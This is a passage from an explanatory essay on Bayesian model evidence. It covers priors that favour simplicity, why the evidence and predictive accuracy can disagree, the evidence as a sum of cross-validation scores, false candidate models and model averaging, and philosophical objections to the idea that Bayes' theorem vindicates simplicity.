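Nobody should believe that this exact sequence was fixed in advance, because there is one such hypothesis for every possible sequence. If we split their total prior probability equally among them, each gets one part in 1,048,576, which exactly cancels the Bayes factor. Someone who initially gave odds of 1,000 to 1 for a fair coin over a sequence fixed in advance still has those odds after seeing the tosses.

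Real hypotheses can be tailor-made to a lesser degree, and then the right prior odds are harder to find. MacKay mentions a 1982 study by Patrick and Wallace of ancient stone circles, for which people had proposed very elaborate geometrical designs. They based the prior odds on the length of the computer program needed to decode the data under each design. MacKay calls this a second sort of Occam's razor, separate from the one in the evidence. He leaves it out of his own work and expects the evidence to matter more when there are plenty of data.

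The simplicity postulate, which Wrinch and Jeffreys proposed in 1921, is also a razor of this second sort. They wanted every quantitative law that scientists might consider to have some prior probability, so that data could in principle establish it. If the list of possible laws is endless, their probabilities can add up to one only if they shrink along the list, for example 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Wrinch and Jeffreys put the simplest laws first. With these numbers, the first law starts 16 times as probable as the fifth, so the fifth needs a Bayes factor of more than 16 to become the more probable of the two.

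The probabilities must eventually shrink to add up to one, but a list with a few complicated laws at the top could also meet that requirement. Putting simple laws first expresses a belief about nature, or about which laws scientists have found to work, and it also depends on how people measure simplicity.

Radford Neal saw no need to prefer simple models when a problem is evidently complex. In his doctoral thesis, he accepts that a simple model will sometimes beat a complex one, and responds by defining a different complex model that captures whatever made the simple one succeed. Andrew Gelman, a statistician who works mainly on social science, quotes this passage with approval. Rasmussen and Ghahramani's sums of waves, described earlier, show how Neal's approach can work, since shrinking the prior variance of the fast waves removed the small model's advantage.

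In *The Coherence Principle*, Jimenez, Peña Garay and colleagues (2026) base the prior odds on established theory rather than on simplicity. They list the well-tested rules of a field, such as conservation laws and the rule that no influence travels faster than light, and count the number $C$ that a model breaks without an independent reason. The model's prior probability is proportional to $e^{-\alpha C}$. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the regularising constant.) With their default of $\alpha = 1$, each such violation multiplies the model's prior odds by 0.37. They suggest calibrating $\alpha$ on past disputes. If rule-breaking models won between 20 and 40 per cent of the time, $\alpha$ should lie between 1.4 and 0.4.

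This penalty does not duplicate the Occam factor, because a model's number of free parameters does not determine how many rules it breaks. The penalty depends heavily on when someone writes the list of rules. Under the accepted rules of 1900, which included absolute time and instantaneous gravity, general relativity breaks about four rules, and its prior odds fall to 0.018. Jefferys and Berger's Bayes factor of 28.6 for Einstein over the "fudged" Newtonian theory would then leave odds of about 2 to 1 for the Newtonian theory, if that theory broke no rules. By 1915 special relativity was well tested, and Newtonian gravity broke at least two of the new rules. The same Bayes factor then gives odds of more than 200 to 1 for Einstein. Jimenez and colleagues accept this dependence and say that the principle would have favoured Newton in 1900.

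They also apply the method to dark energy. The best fits to the DESI data have a ratio of pressure to energy density that crosses −1, which the simplest theories of changing dark energy do not allow. They therefore multiply the odds for such a crossing by 0.37. Applying this factor to Camilleri and colleagues' Bayes factor of 1.55 for evolving dark energy would give odds of about 1.8 to 1 for constant dark energy. But that Bayes factor averages over histories that cross −1 and histories that do not, and the 0.37 should apply only to those that cross. A careful calculation would treat the two kinds of history as separate models, each with its own evidence.

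Gloeckler and colleagues let the user set how strongly the prior favours simpler models. In their PRISM method, each optional component of a model is present with probability $\lambda$, so at $\lambda = 0.1$ every added component divides the prior odds by nine. They argue that the parameter priors implicitly determine what kind of complexity the evidence alone penalises, and that this may not suit the task. Varying $\lambda$ after seeing the data is a good way to test how much the conclusion depends on it, but a value chosen because it gives a pleasing answer no longer expresses prior odds.

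### When more evidence means better predictions

People often use the evidence to pick the model that will do best on new data. In MacKay's interpolation study the two usually agreed, but MacKay gives five reasons why they need not:

1. The error on a test set is noisy unless the test set is large.
2. The model with the most evidence is only the most probable one, and sometimes it is wrong.
3. Two models can arrive at the same fitted curve, and so the same test error, while the one with the broader prior has less evidence.
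4. Test error usually measures the single best-fitting curve, whereas the evidence depends on the whole posterior.
5. All the models may be poor, for example because they share an unsuitable prior.

MacKay thinks the fifth reason the most interesting, because such failures can lead to better priors, as they did in image sharpening.

The third reason is the starting point of *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022), by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues. They distinguish between testing a hypothesis fixed in advance, such as general relativity, which concerns the prior, and choosing a model to use after training, which concerns the posterior. A model with a broad prior may need only a few data points to identify an excellent solution, but its poor early predictions still lower its evidence, as they did for the cubic law of the falling ball.

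Their clearest example uses a sum of sine and cosine waves. They generated 100 noisy points from a function with nine frequencies and compared a model with all nine against a model with only the lowest three. The larger model can produce the true function and fitted it much better, but its log evidence was 28.9, compared with 53.8 for the smaller model, which cannot produce it. That is a Bayes factor of about 65 billion in favour of the smaller model. When they varied the amount of data, the larger model predicted the next point better with about 50 data points or more, but the evidence favoured the smaller model until there were 297.

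The evidence is exact here, which rules out numerical error, but the prior can explain the result. Lotfi and colleagues drew the true coefficients from distributions whose standard deviation fell as frequency rose, reaching 1/81 for the ninth, but both models assumed a standard deviation of 1 for every coefficient. When they gave the nine-frequency model the correct prior, it predicted well with few data and with many, and its evidence was higher too. The example supports MacKay's advice to look for a better prior. It also shows that a Bayes factor can badly mislead someone who wants predictions and has not noticed that the prior is wrong.

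The remedy that Lotfi and colleagues propose is to leave out the early predictions. Their conditional marginal likelihood is

$$\ln P(D_m,\dots,D_n \mid D_1,\dots,D_{m-1}, M) = \sum_{i=m}^{n} \ln P(D_i \mid D_1,\dots,D_{i-1}, M),$$

which is the log evidence without its first $m-1$ terms. In the wave example, conditioning on 85 points gave 28.9 for the nine-frequency model and 11.5 for the smaller one, which reverses the order.

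Lotfi and colleagues also tested 25 neural networks of different depths and widths on photographs. With a regularising constant of 100, networks with more evidence tended to be more accurate. As the constant fell to 0.1 and then 0.001, this correlation became increasingly negative, although the constant hardly affected accuracy. Tuning a separate constant for each layer made the correlation positive again. The conditional score correlated positively with accuracy throughout, but it ranked the largest convolutional networks too low. Those networks were accurate but overconfident, and correcting their overconfidence improved the score.

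This experiment is a weaker argument against model evidence itself, because it used the Laplace approximation. Lotfi and colleagues show how the approximation can fail in a model with one parameter $w$ and data normally distributed around $\sin w$. Widening a uniform prior on $w$ brings in more equally high likelihood peaks, so the true evidence stays roughly constant. The Laplace approximation counts only one peak, so its estimate falls steadily. Neural network posteriors also have many peaks, so some of the negative correlation may come from the approximation.

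In deep kernel learning on standard regression problems, tuning by maximising the conditional score gave better predictions than maximising the evidence when training sets were small, and the gap closed as the sets grew. This doesn't prevent the overfitting described earlier, because the tuning still fits the held-out points used to compute the score.

One theoretical result seems to contradict these findings. If a model's likelihood is bounded, its average error on new data has a guaranteed upper limit that falls as the evidence rises. The error can be well below this limit, though, so a model with low evidence may still predict very well. The guarantee also applies only to a model chosen before seeing the data. Comparing $k$ models weakens it as much as adding $\ln k$ to the divergence from prior to posterior, and tuning a continuous constant amounts to comparing infinitely many models.

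Andreas Kirsch, in a 2023 poster also called *Bayesian model selection*, replies that the conditional score can fail for a similar reason. A model can predict badly because its formula is wrong or because its prior conflicts with the data. With unlimited data, only the formula matters, and the model closest to the truth predicts best. With limited data, the model with the better formula may have the worse prior, and a score that averages predictions over a range of training sizes can then be higher for the model that will predict worse from now on. Kirsch gives a simple regression example of this. *A Critical Exploration of "Bayesian Model Selection, Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization in Neural Networks"*, a review of the original paper, also questions how useful the conditional score is in deep learning.

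### The evidence as a sum of cross-validation scores

The evidence and cross-validation are more closely related than this dispute suggests. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, prove that the log evidence is a sum of cross-validation scores, one for each possible size of the held-out set:

$$\ln P(D \mid M) = \sum_{p=1}^{n} S_p.$$

To get $S_p$, you hold out $p$ of the $n$ measurements, fit the model to the rest, and average the log probability it gives to each held-out measurement. You then average again over every possible choice of $p$ measurements.

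The proof starts by writing the log evidence as a sum of one-step prediction scores. When the order of the data carries no information, the total is the same in any order, so averaging over all orders doesn't change it. In that average, the term for the step where the model has already seen $n-p$ measurements is exactly $S_p$. For 100 measurements, the sum covers more than $10^{30}$ held-out sets, but it can be computed from a single integral. Fong and Holmes also prove that the log probability is the only score of this kind whose total never depends on the order.

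Leave-one-out cross-validation is the first term, $S_1$. The last term, $S_n$, involves no training and scores only the prior. A tenth of the terms come from predictions that use, on average, less than 5 per cent of the data. Fong and Holmes suggest dropping such terms by training on some of the data before scoring begins. Lotfi and colleagues do much the same, but Fong and Holmes average over all the ways to choose the training set.

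They tried this on 100 points from a straight line with known noise, comparing a constant, a line and a quadratic. The table gives each model's log evidence and its score after training on ten points. They rescaled the score to make it comparable with the log evidence. The prior variance applies to every coefficient except the constant term.

| Prior variance | Score | Constant | Line | Quadratic |
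|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Log evidence | −158.8 | −155.6 | −156.1 |
| 0.1 | After ten points | −153.8 | −150.4 | −150.9 |
| 1 | Log evidence | −158.8 | −156.3 | −157.8 |
| 1 | After ten points | −153.8 | −150.8 | −151.9 |
| 10,000 | Log evidence | −158.8 | −160.8 | −166.9 |
| 10,000 | After ten points | −153.8 | −150.9 | −152.3 |

With the widest prior, the evidence favours the constant over the true line by about 7 to 1. Ten training points are enough to remove this problem, but more training makes the line harder to distinguish from the quadratic. After 90 training points with the same prior, the line leads the quadratic by only 0.2, compared with 1.4 after ten, because both models then predict almost equally well.

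Leave-one-out cross-validation is much less sensitive to the width of the prior than the Bayes factor is. In the running example of 100 measurements with an average of 0.2, the total leave-one-out log score favours the free mean by about 1.0 whether the prior standard deviation is 0.1, 1 or 10, assuming the measurements scatter as much as expected. The Bayes factors for the same three priors ranged from 1.9 in favour of the free mean to 13.5 in favour of the zero mean.

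The drawback of leave-one-out appears when the true mean is zero. With a wide prior, the leave-one-out lead of the zero-mean model is roughly $1 - z^2/2$, where $z$ is again the distance from zero in standard errors, so the lead can never be much more than 1, however many measurements there are. The free-mean model scores higher whenever $|z|$ exceeds 1.41, which happens in 16 per cent of experiments at any sample size. By contrast, with $\tau = \sigma$ and a million measurements that average exactly zero, the Bayes factor for the zero mean is 1,000.

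Gronau and Wagenmakers criticised leave-one-out cross-validation for not favouring a true simpler model strongly enough. *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection* replies that this limitation is known and arises when people use the method in a way its supporters do not recommend. Both sides have a point. When the data constrain a free mean to be close to zero, it predicts almost as well as a mean fixed at exactly zero, so a measure of prediction should hardly distinguish the two. For the same reason, such a measure is a poor tool for deciding whether an effect exists.

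### When no candidate is true

In many fields every candidate model is false to some degree. The log evidence still measures how well each model predicted the data, and with enough data it favours the model whose best predictions are closest to the truth. But the posterior probabilities can then become very misleading.

Suppose a coin is fair, but the only two models considered put the chance of heads at 0.4 and 0.65. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the Bayes factor is about 400 billion in favour of 0.4. Someone who started with even odds would be practically certain of the 0.4 model, even though it is false. Comparing the data with that model's predictions reveals the problem, because a coin with a 0.4 chance of heads should give about 400 heads, and 500 is more than six standard deviations away.

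Gelman considers such checks an essential part of data analysis. He thinks the most important result of fitting a model is sometimes discovering that it is wrong, and that treating Bayesian statistics as inference alone puts an unrealistic burden on the model. Bayes factors cannot replace these checks because they compare the candidates only with one another.

Gelman also objects to the preference for small models. He says he has almost never heard anyone in social science complain that a model included an extra variable, while the serious criticisms concern important factors that the model left out. He suspects that the enthusiasm of Jeffreys and MacKay for Occam's razor owes something to physics, where the best theories happen to be simple. In a reply to the essay, William Jefferys agreed that physics and astronomy are unusual in this way. Another reader, an ecologist, worried that building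 ever larger models leads people to fit accidental features of the data.

Gelman objects to using a smaller model's higher evidence as a reason to delete a term. If the effect is probably small but not zero, a prior that shrinks it towards zero describes that belief better than a choice between zero and a wide range. His objection is compatible with the evidence penalty, since a large model with a suitable prior may incur almost no penalty.

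Model averaging, another alternative to choosing one model, keeps all the models and weights their predictions by their posterior probabilities. It avoids the false confidence of picking one model when several are plausible. Jefferys and his colleagues used it for regular variations in astronomy whose physics was too complicated to model, averaging over sums of waves with different numbers of frequencies.

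The averaged estimate still depends on the prior. In the running example with $\tau = 1$ and even prior odds, the free-mean model has a posterior probability of 0.42 and estimates the mean at 0.198, so the averaged estimate is 0.083. With $\tau = 10$, the probability drops to 0.07 and the averaged estimate to 0.014. Fitting only the free-mean model gives about 0.2 in both cases. This favours Gelman's approach unless there is a real chance that the mean is exactly zero.

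Averaging can also fail when no candidate is true. In the coin example, the posterior weight soon concentrates on 0.4, so the average predicts heads 40 per cent of the time. An equal mixture of the two false models would predict 52.5 per cent, which is much closer to the truth. The posterior weights measure how probable it is that each model alone generated the data, so they never settle on a mixture.

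### Whether the evidence vindicates simplicity

The automatic razor is often described as the rule that Bayes' theorem favours the simpler of two theories that both fit the data. Philosophers have challenged this on two grounds. The first concerns ordinary curve-fitting. Any prior that adds up to one must put nearly all its probability on a limited range of slopes, so it almost rules out very steep lines. If the true line is very steep, the data may favour a more complex curve even though the line fits perfectly.

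A small calculation confirms this. Let the line be $y = bx$ and the curve $y = bx + cx^2$, where $b$ and $c$ have independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and measurements have a standard error of 0.1. Both formulas can exactly fit a single measurement of $y = 3$ at $x = 1$. The line needs a slope of 3, which is improbable under its prior, while the curve can reach the point with $b$ and $c$ both near 1.5. The Bayes factor is 6.5 in favour of the curve.

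A second measurement of $y = 6$ at $x = 2$, on the same line, changes the Bayes factor to 7.7 in favour of the line over the curve. The curve now fits only if $c$ is close to zero, so the penalty for its extra freedom outweighs the benefit. With both measurements on the line, the evidence would still favour the curve if the slope were more than about 10.8. More measurements raise this limit but never remove it. Heavier-tailed priors reduce the problem. With Cauchy priors of scale 1, a single precise measurement can never favour the curve by more than 2 to 1, however steep the line.

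The objection therefore shows that the simpler theory does not always win when both fit. A Bayesian can reply that steep lines are rare under the prior. If the slope really came from that prior, a single measurement would favour the curve over a true line about 24 per cent of the time, and slopes beyond 10.8 would practically never occur. This defence is good when the prior reflects real knowledge of the likely slopes, but weak when the prior is only a software default, because the data may then be unusual under a prior that nobody believes.

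The other challenge is that probability theory seems to rule out evidence ever making the simpler of two nested models the more probable one. A special case can never be more probable than the family that contains it, just as rain on Monday cannot be more probable than rain on some day of the week. The zero-mean model is a special case of "the mean is some number", yet the running example with $\tau = 10$ gives it a probability of 0.93 from even odds.

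The usual reply is to make the models mutually exclusive by reading the richer one as "the mean is some number other than zero". This changes none of the calculations if the prior is continuous, because a single point then has zero probability. A zero mean then has probability 0.93, a non-zero mean has 0.07, and "the mean is some number" has 1, as it should.

When the list of possible values is short, this change affects the Bayes factor. Suppose the earlier coin, with possible biases of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, gives 10 heads in 20 tosses. The Bayes factor for the fair coin is 2.7 against the full list, but 17.8 against the list without 0.5. The hypotheses are mutually exclusive only in the second comparison, so only 17.8 can be converted into odds between them.

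The reply resolves the contradiction, but it limits what the evidence can show about simplicity. When the quadratic law for a falling ball beats the cubic, the rejected hypothesis is that a cubic term is present. The family of all laws up to the cubic includes the quadratic law, so it remains at least as probable. Anyone who defines a simple theory as one that makes a more specific claim has to accept that simple theories are never more probable than the general ones that include them.

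The reply also requires a reason to give the special value its own share of the prior probability. Under a continuous prior alone, the probability that the mean is exactly zero is zero, and no amount of data can raise it. Equal prior odds between a zero and a non-zero mean therefore assume that zero is special before any data arrive. Jeffreys accepted this openly, and it is reasonable where a theory predicts the value, as Mendel's theory predicts the 3:1 ratio. Where no theory singles out zero, much of the support for the simpler model comes from the decision to treat zero as special.

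Finally, removing points cannot make some pairs of models mutually exclusive. Two normal priors for a mean, with standard deviations of 1 and 10, allow the same values. The Bayes factor between them compares the hypothesis that the mean was drawn from the narrow distribution with the hypothesis that it was drawn from the wide one. That makes sense for a quantity that varies from case to case, such as the effects of different drugs. For a single constant of nature, it is harder to say what it would mean for either prior to be true, and the Bayes factor is easier to defend as a measure of which prior predicted the data better.
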